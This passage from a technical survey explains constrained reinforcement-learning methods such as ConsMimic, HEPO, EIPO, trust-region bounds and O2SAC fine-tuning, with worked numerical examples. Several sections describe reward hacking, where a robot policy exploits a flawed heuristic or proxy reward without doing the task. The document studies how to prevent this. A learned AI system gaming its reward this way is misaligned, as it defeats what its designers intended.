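Robot training offers a clear case of a second objective. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, teach robots to imitate the style of recorded movements without getting worse at their task. Their method, ConsMimic, solves

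maximise J_style(π) subject to J(π) ≥ (1 − ε) J_best

Here the multiplier λ sets how much style the robot gives up for task performance. Training begins with the task reward alone, and the resulting policy's average return becomes the first J_best. Any higher average later replaces it. Since the robot has already achieved J_best, the return requirement remains achievable.

ConsMimic trains with PPO, using the advantage σ(λ)A_task + (1 − σ(λ))A_style, where σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^−λ) and both advantages are normalised to a common scale. At λ = 0 the two advantages count equally, and at λ = 2 the task gets 88 per cent of the weight. The weights always add to 1, so a large multiplier λ cannot produce huge updates. Wen and colleagues accept losing the exact constrained optimum in exchange for stability.

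They tested ConsMimic on six simulated tasks with a robot arm, a quadruped and a humanoid. The humanoid's demonstrations came from flat ground, but two of its tasks involved stairs and stepping stones. With a fixed style weight of one half, the policy imitated the demonstrations well but failed on both terrains. ConsMimic's task reward stayed close to that of task-only training, and it imitated the demonstrations better than any other method that could do the tasks. On a real ANYmal-D quadruped, mechanical energy use fell by 14.5 per cent.

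### Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization

Many task rewards only record success, such as 1 for opening a cabinet and 0 otherwise, which gives an untrained policy little to learn from. Engineers therefore write a heuristic reward h that frequently rewards progress, such as moving the hand towards the handle. A policy may then learn to get a high heuristic reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

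Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, use a return constraint against this. Let J be the return from the task reward r, H the return from h, and π_H a policy trained on h alone. Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO) solves

maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

For a fixed multiplier λ (α in the paper), this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward (1 + λ)r + h. The weight on the task reward increases while π does worse at the task than π_H and decreases while π does better.

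HEPO does not need a finished π_H, because it trains both policies together. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Each policy collects half of the batch, so the total amount of data is the same as in ordinary PPO.
2. PPO updates π on the whole batch, using the advantage (1 + λ)A_r + A_h. Probability ratios correct for the half that π_H collected.
3. PPO updates π_H on the same batch, using A_h alone.
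4. The algorithm estimates J(π) − J(π_H) and adjusts λ.

This constraint is also redundant if both policies reach their optima. If π maximises J + H and π_H maximises H, then J(π) + H(π) ≥ J(π_H) + H(π_H) and H(π) ≤ H(π_H), so J(π) ≥ J(π_H). The constraint therefore holds at λ = 0, where the objective is simply J + H. HEPO's constraint can matter only because real training is imperfect, and π may fall behind π_H or settle at a poor local optimum.

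The constraint also does not exclude reward hacking. Suppose opening the cabinet gives J = 1 and H = 2, while hovering at the handle gives J = 0 and H = 4. The heuristic policy hovers, so J(π_H) = 0 and hovering meets the constraint. Hovering also has the larger sum, 4 against 3, so it is HEPO's best policy.

### HEPO's results

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine tasks from IsaacGym, a robot simulator, and 20 two-handed manipulation tasks from the Bi-DexHands benchmark, with five runs per task. The benchmarks supply carefully engineered heuristic rewards, so the policy trained on h alone is a strong baseline. They normalised returns so that this policy scored 1 and a random policy scored 0.

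HEPO had the highest interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs. Its probability of improvement, the chance that a HEPO run beats a heuristic-only run on the same task with ties counted as half, was 62 per cent. The confidence interval was entirely above 50, which indicates a real gain. But heuristic-only runs came out ahead in the other 38 per cent of comparisons, again counting ties as half, and that would be too often for a guarantee against regression. The comparison is also indirect, because it used a separately trained heuristic policy rather than the π_H inside HEPO.

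Training on the task reward alone did much worse than training with heuristics. Maximising J + H, with equal weights on every task, scored slightly below heuristic-only training. In further tests on three tasks, the results of maximising J + H depended strongly on the weight of h, while HEPO did well over a wide range of weights. So although the two problems have the same solution in theory, adjusting the weight and training a second policy made a difference in practice.

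A second study used heuristics from non-experts. Twelve graduate students with varying experience of robotics each wrote a reward for opening a cabinet with a robot arm, and revised it after watching the resulting policies. Half worked with HEPO and half with PPO. Lee and colleagues then trained both algorithms on all twelve final rewards. In this study, a score of 1 is the performance of PPO with the benchmark's own engineered reward.

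| | Interquartile mean | Probability of beating heuristic-only PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic-only PPO | 0.44 | 50% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO did significantly better with nine of the twelve rewards. Two of the students' rewards had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Others had badly chosen weights, such as an action penalty of 1 instead of the original 7.5.

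These figures are weaker evidence for the constraint than they appear, because the study did not include J + H. HEPO trains on the task reward and heuristic-only PPO doesn't, so some of the improvement may come from that alone. HEPO's average scores correlated at 0.9 with those of heuristic-only PPO across the twelve rewards, so good heuristics still matter, as expected when the reference is only as good as the heuristic it was trained on.

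### Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization

HEPO builds on Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), an earlier method with a stricter reference. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) studied exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses help in games where points are rare but distract the agent when points are easy to find. EIPO maximises the task return plus the bonus, and requires the task return to equal the best that any policy can achieve. Because that best return is unknown, EIPO uses the return of a policy trained on the task reward alone instead.

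This constraint matters because maximising the sum can sacrifice task return for the bonus. In the cabinet example, a policy that learned the task from r alone would open the cabinet, so the constraint would become J(π) ≥ 1. The multiplier λ would then rise until it exceeded 1, when opening the cabinet, worth (1 + λ) + 2, beats hovering, worth 4. But a robot that succeeds only by accident may never learn the task from r alone, in which case the reference's return would be 0 and the constraint would have no effect.

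The robot experiments showed this weakness. EIPO beat task-only training on the 29 tasks but did not surpass heuristic-only training. When Lee and colleagues gave HEPO a task-only reference policy on three tasks, performance fell, sometimes below that of heuristic-only training. The reference policy also collects half the data, so the drop could have come from a weaker constraint, less useful experience, or both.

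EIPO alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy, trained on both rewards, collects data to improve the task-only policy. In the other, the task-only policy collects data to improve the mixed one. The algorithm switches stages when the current one stops making progress, and updates the multiplier only after the mixed policy's stage. HEPO collects data with both policies at once. In the same three-task setting, alternating collection caused a mid-training drop in performance that HEPO's normal scheme avoided. Lee and colleagues suspect that data from only one policy was too poorly suited to improving the other.

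On 61 Atari games, EIPO's probability of improvement over task-only training was 65 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for adding the bonus directly. Two of the games show why a single fixed weight on the bonus is a bad compromise.

| Mean score | Task reward only | Task reward plus bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 15,352 |

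Chen and colleagues also compared EIPO with a method that keeps the two policies similar but does not constrain the return. That method did no better against task-only training than a tuned version of the plain sum, which is evidence that the constraint itself contributes.

EIPO may not always meet its requirement. In about a dozen of the 61 games, its mean score was below that of task-only training, for example 901 against 1,053 in Amidar. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since most comparisons use only a few runs. With a different exploration bonus, EIPO did poorly in Enduro, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its inability to switch the bonus off completely. The bonus h remains in the reward (1 + λ)r + h for any finite multiplier λ.

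### A reference that keeps changing

In both methods the reference starts out untrained, so requiring π to be as good as the reference gives no protection early in training. The reference may also get worse later. If π_H's success rate falls from 80 to 30 per cent as it learns to exploit the heuristic, the constraint allows π's success rate to fall to 30 per cent too.

In *TGRL*, Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) train a student on task rewards and on imitation of a teacher, with the constraint that its return must be at least that of a second student trained on task rewards alone. In the Lagrangian, the weight of imitation falls from w to w/(1 + λ) as the multiplier λ rises from zero. They prove that, if rewards and the imitation term are bounded, the duality gap is zero for each fixed value of the second student's return, and also in the limit if those values converge.

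A moving reference therefore need not make the final solution worse. The result doesn't limit how long the policy may stay below the reference before then, or show that deep networks converge. If the reference approaches the best possible policy, no policy can do strictly better, so Slater's condition fails and the multiplier may have to grow without limit. ConsMimic avoids this by requiring only a fraction of the best return.

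*CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) bases the constraint on the policy's own recent return instead. The agent explores as widely as possible while keeping its task return at or above its previous return times a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.1, a policy with a return of 10 must reach 11 next, but if its return drops to 5, the requirement drops to 5.5. The rule shifts the agent from exploring to collecting reward as it improves, and was not designed to preserve a skill.

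| Method | Required task return | Can the requirement fall? |
|---|---|---|
| HEPO | That of a policy trained on the heuristic reward | Yes |
| EIPO and TGRL | That of a policy trained on the task reward | Yes |
| CIM | The policy's own previous return times a factor above 1 | Yes |
| ConsMimic | A fraction of the best average return so far | No |

For fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the pretrained policy avoids the problem in the first three rows, because it can't get worse.

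### Estimating the return gap

The multiplier's update requires the gap J(π) − J(π_ref). Shenfeld and colleagues estimate it from stored data, correcting for the policies that collected the data, because running both policies and comparing their average returns takes too many episodes. If two policies each succeed about half the time, then after 100 episodes with each, the difference in success rates has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

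HEPO uses the performance difference lemma to estimate the gap J(π) − J(π_H) from advantages, without running π_H. At each step of an episode collected by π, the advantage is estimated as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of a state under π_H. In the discounted sum of these terms, the values of all intermediate states cancel, leaving the episode's return minus V at the starting state. Averaging this difference over many episodes gives the estimate of J(π) − J(π_H).

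HEPO does run π_H, so it can make the same calculation in the other direction and average the two:

gap ≈ ½ [average of π_H's advantages over π's data − average of π's advantages over π_H's data]

Averaging the two directions can cancel errors in the critics. Suppose π has a true return of 5.1 and π_H has 5.0, but both critics overestimate by 0.2. The first direction gives 5.1 − 5.2 = −0.1, which wrongly suggests that π is worse. The second gives 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3, and the average is the correct 0.1. Errors of different sizes would cancel only partly. HEPO trains both critics on the pooled data, which makes similar errors likely but also pulls both estimates towards a value between the two policies' returns. If the critics became identical, the estimated gap would have the right sign but half the right size.

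EIPO's estimate uses data from the task-only policy alone. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's probability under the mixed policy to its probability under the task-only policy, and clips the ratio as PPO does. With EIPO's threshold of 0.1, an action that is three times as probable under the mixed policy counts as +1.1 if its advantage is +1 and as −3 if its advantage is −1, so the estimate errs on the cautious side. But it can miss failures in states that only the mixed policy reaches, because the data don't include those states. The derivation also assumes that the two policies are identical at the start of each stage that trains the mixed policy. Chen and colleagues leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

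Even with both directions, the multiplier's gradient is noisy, and Lee and colleagues report that it "tends to become explosive". They take the median of the last eight estimates and pass it to Adam with a step size of 0.01, starting from λ = 0. This steadies the multiplier but delays its response. After a sudden drop in performance, about half of the eight estimates must reflect the drop before the median changes sign. Adam then raises λ by roughly 0.01 per update, so doubling the weight of the task reward takes about 100 updates, during which the policy can remain below the reference.

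## Constraining distance from the reference

A return constraint responds slowly, and only after the policy has got worse. A distance constraint can act at every update because it needs only the action probabilities of the current and reference policies, which their networks compute directly. But it doesn't involve the return, so it prevents regression only if a policy that acts almost like the reference earns almost as high a return. The argument for this starts from an exact identity and then makes an approximation whose error depends on the distance between the policies.

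### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove the performance difference lemma, the exact formula that HEPO uses to estimate the gap between two policies' returns:

J(π) − J(π_ref) = E_π[A_ref(s₀,a₀) + γA_ref(s₁,a₁) + γ²A_ref(s₂,a₂) + …]

E_π is the average over the states and actions that occur when π runs, and A_ref(s,a) is the advantage under the reference. The return of π therefore cannot fall below that of the reference if the actions of π have a non-negative average advantage in every state.

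Errors in the critic will lead π to choose worse actions in some states, and the damage depends on how often π visits those states, which is unknown before π is run. The usual prediction of π's return, L(π), therefore averages over the states that the reference visits, while still using π's action probabilities. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, one policy's action values predict another's performance well when the two visit similar states, which they do if the policies are similar enough.

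### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, makes the policies similar by mixing them. It finds a policy π′ that looks better than the current policy π and follows it only a small fraction α of the time:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α)π(a|s) + απ′(a|s)

Until the agent first takes an action from π′, it is in exactly the states that π would have reached. The prediction L can go wrong only after that, and the probability of an earlier action from π′ is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ at step t. This gives the bound

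J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2αε[1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − α))]

where ε is the largest average advantage of π′ in any state, positive or negative. For small α, the predicted gain is proportional to α and the subtracted term to α², so a small enough step always improves the return if π′ has a positive average advantage.

The policy updates can be tiny. Suppose rewards and returns are both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and π′ has an average advantage of 0.1 on the return's scale. Kakade and Langford's rule sets α to 0.00025, so the agent follows π′ in one time step out of 4,000, and the guaranteed improvement in return is 0.00125.

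Their guarantee also applies to the return from a starting distribution that the algorithm chooses, preferably one spread widely over the states. They note that an update cannot, in general, improve both this return and the return from the task's own starting states. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) adds that no version of the method yet keeps the guarantee at each step when used with function approximators, such as neural networks.

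### The trust-region bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound from mixtures to any two policies. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. If α is now the largest total variation in any state, then

J(π) ≥ L(π) − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] · α²

where ε is the largest advantage of any single action, positive or negative. The square of the total variation is at most the KL divergence, so the bound still holds with the largest KL divergence in place of α². At π = π_old the right-hand side equals J(π_old), so an algorithm that maximises it at every update never lowers the return.

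The theorem also holds if the older policy is a frozen reference. L must then use the reference's advantages, but an online critic normally estimates the current policy's.

Schulman and colleagues found that this penalty would make the steps very small. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that the updates stay within (1 − γ)/(8γ) of the old policy, which is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1. To allow larger steps, the practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a chosen limit on the average KL divergence, but the proof that the return never falls no longer applies.

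### A walk beside a cliff

Suppose an agent has to walk 100 steps beside a cliff and earns a reward of 1 for each step it completes. At every step, the reference policy has a small probability of taking a fatal action, and fine-tuning multiplies that probability by ten.

| | Reference | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fatal action, per step | 0.1% | 1% |
| Probability of surviving all 100 steps | 90% | 37% |
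| Return at γ = 0.99 | 60.8 | 43.1 |

In each state, D(π_ref‖π) is 0.0067 and D(π‖π_ref) is 0.014. Schulman and colleagues use the first, but the bound is valid with either because both limit the total variation, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. With ε = 1, the penalty is 39,600 times the divergence, so the bound subtracts 267 or 557. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return is always between 0 and 100, so subtracting this much leaves a bound that guarantees nothing.

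The true ε is much larger than 1, because the fatal action forfeits the rest of the walk and so has an advantage of about −61 at the first step. The next table uses that value. Kakade and Langford's bound also applies, because the new policy is a mixture that follows the reference 99.1 per cent of the time and jumps off the cliff otherwise.

| Bound | Amount subtracted from L(π) |
|---|---|
| Trust-region bound with D(π_ref‖π) | 16,200 |
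| Trust-region bound with total variation | 195 |
| Kakade and Langford's bound for mixtures | 52 |

L(π) is 38.1, only 5 below the true return, but even the tightest of the three bounds allows for an error ten times that size, so it guarantees only that the return is at least −14. The KL version is the loosest because the fatal action is rare. The total variation is 0.009, and its square is about an eightieth of the KL divergence.

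An agent with exact advantages would reject this update because L(π) predicts a large drop. The danger arises when the critic wrongly rates the fatal action as good, because then only the distance limit restrains the policy. A limit of 0.014 on D(π‖π_ref) would allow survival to fall to 37 per cent. Keeping survival above 85 per cent would require a limit of about 0.00015.

A limit that tight would also block improvements. If the reference took the fatal action 1 per cent of the time, reducing this to 0.1 per cent would raise survival from 37 to 90 per cent, but would require a KL divergence of 0.0067. Distance measures only how much the action probabilities change, so a shift of the same size between two harmless actions would count just as much.

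The bound gets looser as tasks get longer. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers a task of 4,096 undiscounted steps, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per step and a maximum total reward of 1. The classical bound on the error is then 1,677. The paper derives bounds that grow more slowly with the number of steps. The tightest is 8.2, or 4.1 when the total variation is known to be small, but both figures still exceed the maximum reward.

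### What a distance limit can still do

The constraint can help even when its worst-case bound is vacuous. In the first section's example, the critic overestimated the bad action B, and plain SAC updates raised B's probability from 13 to 73 per cent. ANCHOR, the method of Cho and colleagues, maximises Q minus β times D(π‖π_ref), where the reference is the frozen pretrained policy. In each state, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β). With β = 4, B's probability rises only to 19 per cent, and the policy's true value falls from 9.2 to 8.9, compared with 5.6 under SAC. If B had been worth 12, as the critic estimated, ANCHOR's policy would have earned 10.4, less than SAC's 11.5.

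Their theoretical case is that a policy near the reference stays where the critic is accurate. They prove that the critic's average error under the new policy differs from its average error under the reference by at most

2Q_max × (sum of absolute differences between the two policies' visit frequencies)

where Q_max is the largest possible value and each policy's frequencies add up to 1. If the critic is accurate where the reference goes, it remains fairly accurate where a policy with similar visit frequencies goes.

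This again requires that similar policies visit similar states. Cho and colleagues assume that the difference in visit frequencies is at most a constant times the average total variation between the policies. That constant would have to be about 65 beside the cliff, and the resulting limit would be four times the largest possible error. The assumption is more reasonable for tasks where the next action can correct a small mistake.

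The experiments support the constraint better than they support this explanation. In three tasks, keeping the KL penalty at full strength suppressed the early collapse, while removing it led to large drops. The benefit was clearest when the pretrained policy already succeeded often. Adding the penalty to IQL also reduced the early drop but didn't improve final performance. But Cho and colleagues found no reliable signs of critic error before the collapses. In one test they measured how often the current critic preferred the new policy's action while the critic from the end of training preferred the pretrained policy's. This measure sometimes rose without a collapse, and some collapses came without a clear rise. The test used only three runs per task and treated the final critic as correct, so it doesn't rule out critic error as a cause.

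### Where to measure the distance

A single number for the distance between two policies is usually an average over states. TRPO averages over the states the old policy visited. Cho and colleagues average over the pretrained policy's states in their proof, but over states from the online replay buffer in their algorithm.

The choice of states over which the divergence is averaged can change the result greatly. Suppose the reference reaches a narrow ledge in one step out of 1,000, and the new policy has a KL divergence of 2 from it there but acts identically everywhere else. Averaged over the reference's states, the divergence is 0.002. If the new policy spends half its time on the ledge, the average over its own states is 1. Only the second average is large enough to show the change, but measuring it requires running the new policy. Averaging over a replay buffer is a compromise, but it reacts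 late. If the buffer holds 100,000 steps and the agent has spent only the last 1,000 on the ledge, those steps make up 1 per cent of the samples.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that limiting the average divergence over the old policy's states to δ is enough to bound the loss, and CPO later used the same bound. But this bound still depends on the largest average advantage in any state, however rarely the policy visits it. Li and colleagues prove that a limit on the average divergence cannot limit the maximum divergence, because a state with a divergence of 1 adds almost nothing to the average if it is rare enough.

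Limiting the divergence in every sampled state is feasible, however. *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (Zentner, Huang et al., 2023) describes FixPO, a method that raises a Lagrange multiplier when the largest divergence in a batch is too high. After the ordinary updates, FixPO checks all the sampled states and takes extra gradient steps to reduce the divergence until none exceeds the limit. On a simulated walking robot, these extra steps numbered 5 to 10, on top of the usual 160. Without them, average reward was higher on most tasks, but some runs did badly because the limit did not hold reliably. FixPO limits the change from the previous policy, so using it for fine-tuning would require replacing that policy with a fixed reference.

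Limiting the policy's distance from the reference in every state still offers little protection in states the reference was not trained on, because a policy that copies the reference there may fail in the same way.

A more direct approach is to compare the states that the two policies visit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies agents trained on a flawed reward and penalised for departing from a base policy. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the flawed reward favours spending less on insulin. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, so its action probabilities were similar, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) at the best weight for each kind of penalty.

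| | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic control | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| KL penalty on visit frequencies | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

The penalty on actions clearly improved results in traffic control but brought essentially no improvement in the other two tasks. Visit frequencies are harder to use because there is no formula for them. Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the divergence.

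Visit frequencies also do not always separate good changes from bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any penalty weight would rank a good policy above both the frozen original and a policy that exploited the flawed reward. In two of the four test settings, no weight did so in any of ten runs with KL divergence. A penalty cannot work if the exploiting policy earns more of the flawed reward than the good policy and is no farther from the original.

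### Choosing a measure

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that the KL divergence D(π‖π_ref) penalises the new policy for taking actions that are unlikely under the reference, while the reverse order, D(π_ref‖π), penalises it for dropping actions the reference takes. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a third measure, the χ² divergence, which is the sum of π(a|s)²/π_ref(a|s) over all actions, minus 1. They apply it to visit frequencies, but it also works for action probabilities. The table shows all three measures when probability shifts between two actions.

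| Change in the action's probability | D(π‖π_ref) | D(π_ref‖π) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 0.014 | 0.0067 | 0.081 |
| From 0.0001% to 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 | 100 |
| From 1% to 0.1% | 0.0067 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| From 1% to 0.0001% | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

When the new policy takes an action that the reference almost never takes, such as stepping off the cliff, D(π‖π_ref) and especially χ² penalise it heavily, while D(π_ref‖π) hardly changes. D(π_ref‖π) does impose a heavy penalty if the new policy stops taking a rare but useful action, such as catching a fall, but the other two hardly change in that case. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, χ² generally did as well as KL divergence or better.

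KL divergence is a poor measure of distance between nearly deterministic policies because it can be very large even when their actions barely differ. Suppose both policies draw a motor command from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and their means differ by 0.1. The divergence is 0.1²/(2σ²), which is 0.5 at σ = 0.1 but 50 at σ = 0.01. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested the effect with a reference whose mean action achieved 60 per cent of optimal performance. Reducing the reference's variance made the penalty and its gradients explode and training become unstable, although the mean action was as good as before.

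For a deterministic actor such as TD3's, the usual measure is the squared difference between the two actions, ‖π(s) − π_ref(s)‖². Up to a constant factor, this is the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same fixed variance, so it is symmetric and stays finite. But it doesn't account for how precise the reference is in each state. If a stochastic reference steers with a standard deviation of 0.5 on open ground and 0.05 beside a cliff, shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 on open ground and 2 beside the cliff. The squared difference is 0.01 in both places.

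The trust-region bound gives no support here either. If two deterministic policies choose even slightly different actions, the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, so a guarantee would need further assumptions about how smoothly the environment responds to actions.

### When the data come from another policy

Some methods estimate both the objective and the penalty from recorded actions, weighting each by the ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). This is correct if the reference chose those actions. During fine-tuning, they may come from older policies or from human demonstrations. Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, works out what happens if the method doesn't correct for this. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy becomes

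π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp{[A(s,a) − c(s) · π_ref(a|s)/π_data(a|s)]/β}

where π_data is the policy that produced the data and c(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the data come from the reference, the ratio is 1 and c(s) lowers all actions by the same factor. Otherwise it usually lowers actions that are rare in the data more than the others, which biases the policy towards common ones.

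For example, suppose the reference takes a good and a bad action equally often, their advantages are 1 and −1, and β is 1. The best policy takes the good action 88 per cent of the time if the data come from the reference, 83 per cent if the good action makes up only 10 per cent of the data, and 99 per cent if it makes up 90 per cent. The policy's distance from the reference differs across the three cases, even though the reference and the penalty weight are the same.

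Liu removes the bias by learning an extra scale factor for each state, which takes over the role of c(s). ANCHOR avoids the problem by drawing new actions from the current policy in each recorded state and comparing that policy with the reference directly. The data still determine which states count most, and because a single network has to fit them all, it may stay close to the reference in common states and drift away in rare ones.

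## Constrained fine-tuning against the best policy so far

A frozen reference can't get worse, but it limits further improvement once the policy outperforms it. Luo and colleagues update the reference during fine-tuning. After correcting the critic, they fine-tune the policy while limiting its distance from the reference, and test it at regular intervals. Whenever the current policy gets a higher return than the reference, it becomes the new reference. The method needs only the offline policy, so it can follow any offline algorithm. Its versions for SAC, TD3 and PPO are O2SAC, O2TD3 and O2PPO.

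### Preparing the critic

Luo and colleagues support re-evaluation, which trains a new critic for the frozen offline policy, with an error bound. After many training iterations, the critic's error is at most

√(Cε)/(1 − γ), where ε is at least 22V² log(F/δ)/N

Here C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state-action pair more often than the behaviour policy did, V is the largest possible value, F is the number of functions the critic can represent, N is the number of transitions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Suppose rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, so V is 100, and suppose δ is 0.05 and the dataset has a million transitions. Even in the best case, C = 1, the bound exceeds V once F reaches 5. A neural network can represent far more than five functions, so the support for re-evaluation comes from experiments.

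Alignment then alternates between two updates. An ordinary actor update moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, which exposes the overestimated ones. The critic update lowers those estimates by minimising

average of (Q(s,a) − Q′(s,a))² + average of (Q(s,ȧ) − Q̄(s,ȧ))²

where Q′ is the capped value from the first section, ȧ is the offline policy's preferred action, and Q̄ is a slow-moving copy of the critic. The second term keeps the value of the preferred action from sinking along with the others. In O2TD3, the cap is Q(s,ȧ)/(1 + d²) for an action at distance d from ȧ. If ȧ is worth 10, an action 0.2 away can be worth at most 9.6. For negative values, the method multiplies by 1 + d² instead.

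On one graphics card, re-evaluation for a Hopper task took about an hour and alignment took two hours, compared with 5.4 hours for CQL pretraining. Neither re-evaluation nor alignment interacts with the environment.

Alignment trains the actor, so it produces a slightly different policy, which becomes the first reference. Over twelve datasets, this change raised the policies' total score from 1,008 to 1,041 for O2SAC and lowered it from 991 to 975 for O2TD3. For the HalfCheetah policy that fell from 91.99 to 78.64, fine-tuning would start with the weaker policy as its reference and accept a policy that scores 80 as an improvement. An engineer could avoid this by comparing the two policies before fine-tuning and keeping the original as a fallback.

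### Actor, critic and multiplier

The fine-tuning problem is

maximise J(π) subject to average of f(π, π_ref) < τ

O2SAC uses the log ratio log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) for f, whose average over the policy's own actions is D(π‖π_ref). Its actor maximises the average of

Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) − λ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

The critic minimises the average of (Q(s,a) − y)², with the target

y = r + γ[Q̄(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) − λ log(π(a′|s′)/π_ref(a′|s′))]

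and the multiplier follows dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(average of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − τ))

O2TD3 drops the entropy terms and replaces the log ratio with (π(s) − π_ref(s))², the squared difference between the two actions.

For given estimates, O2SAC's best policy in each state is

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(λ/(α+λ)) · exp(Q(s,a)/(α+λ))

At λ = 0 this is SAC's policy, and as λ grows it approaches the reference. In the first section's example, where action B is overestimated, setting λ = 4 and keeping α = 2 lowers B's probability from 73 per cent under plain SAC to 28 per cent and raises the policy's true value from 5.6 to 8.3. Alignment would have removed this error beforehand, but online training can produce new ones.

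The penalty is part of the critic's target, as in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. The critic then estimates future reward minus future penalties, so the actor also avoids states that would later require it to depart from the reference. The policy and the reference start out identical, so the penalty is initially zero and doesn't disturb the alignment.

This design has a drawback when the reference changes. Suppose λ is 2, γ is 0.99 and the policy diverges from the reference by 0.1 at every step. Future penalties then lower each of the critic's estimates by about 20. If the current policy becomes the reference, the true penalty immediately drops to zero, but the estimates stay about 20 too low until the critic learns the change. If the critic corrects some actions sooner than others, it can misrank them, as in the switch from a pessimistic critic to SAC.

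After preparing the critic, O2SAC repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy for one step and store the transition.
2. Update the entropy weight α and the multiplier λ.
3. Update the critic, then the actor.
4. Every 1,000 steps, test the policy. If its return is higher than the reference's, copy it into the reference.

In the main experiments, each training batch takes half its transitions from the offline dataset and half from online experience. Starting without any offline data reduced O2SAC's total gain from 226 to 202 points. Loading the whole dataset into one buffer reduced it to 163, probably because old transitions of mixed quality then outnumbered the new ones.

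### What the thresholds allow

Luo and colleagues choose τ based on how far the policy's mean action may move. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means d apart, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). A threshold of 0.125 therefore allows the mean to move by up to half a standard deviation, and a threshold of 2.0 allows up to two standard deviations.

TD3's policy has no standard deviation, so O2TD3 uses the size of the exploration noise as σ and limits d² directly. The thresholds rise linearly during training and depend on the quality of the data. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from that policy's training buffer, and "expert" data from a fully trained policy. "Medium-expert" combines medium and expert data.

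| Version and data | σ | Threshold τ | Permitted shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2SAC, medium and medium-replay | Policy's own | 0.125 to 2.0 | σ/2 to 2σ |
| O2SAC, medium-expert and expert | Policy's own | 0.005 to 0.125 | σ/10 to σ/2 |
| O2TD3, medium and medium-replay | 0.1 | 0.0025 to 0.01 | σ/2 to σ |
| O2TD3, medium-expert and expert | 0.05 | 0.000025 to 0.000625 | σ/10 to σ/2 |

Luo and colleagues describe the upper limit in the third row as two standard deviations, but a threshold of 0.01 allows the mean to move by only one standard deviation. A shift of two would need a threshold of 0.04.

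The constraint loosens quickly at first because the permitted shift grows with the square root of τ. With medium data, O2SAC's limit reaches 1.09σ a quarter of the way from the first threshold to the last. The shifts in the table are for a single motor. KL divergence adds up across motors, so a robot with six motors can shift one by 2σ at τ = 2.0, or all six by 0.82σ each.

None of these numbers is expressed in terms of return. On the walk beside the cliff, a divergence of 0.014 was enough to make most walks fatal, and O2SAC's starting threshold for medium data is nine times as large. Tighter thresholds for expert data make sense because a good policy can lose more return and gain less, but the engineer has to know how good the data are and how much a small change in the policy can reduce the return on the task.

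### One multiplier update

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.5, λ is 2 (its starting value in the experiments), and the step size β is 0.1. A batch of four samples has log ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.8. Their average is 0.6, which is 0.1 above τ, so dual ascent raises λ to 2.01.

In practice, Luo and colleagues weight the samples. One multiplier serves every state, and they were concerned that a batch with many samples under the threshold could lower it abruptly. They therefore wanted samples over the threshold to count for more. The printed weight is

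ω = |0.7 − 1(f > τ)|

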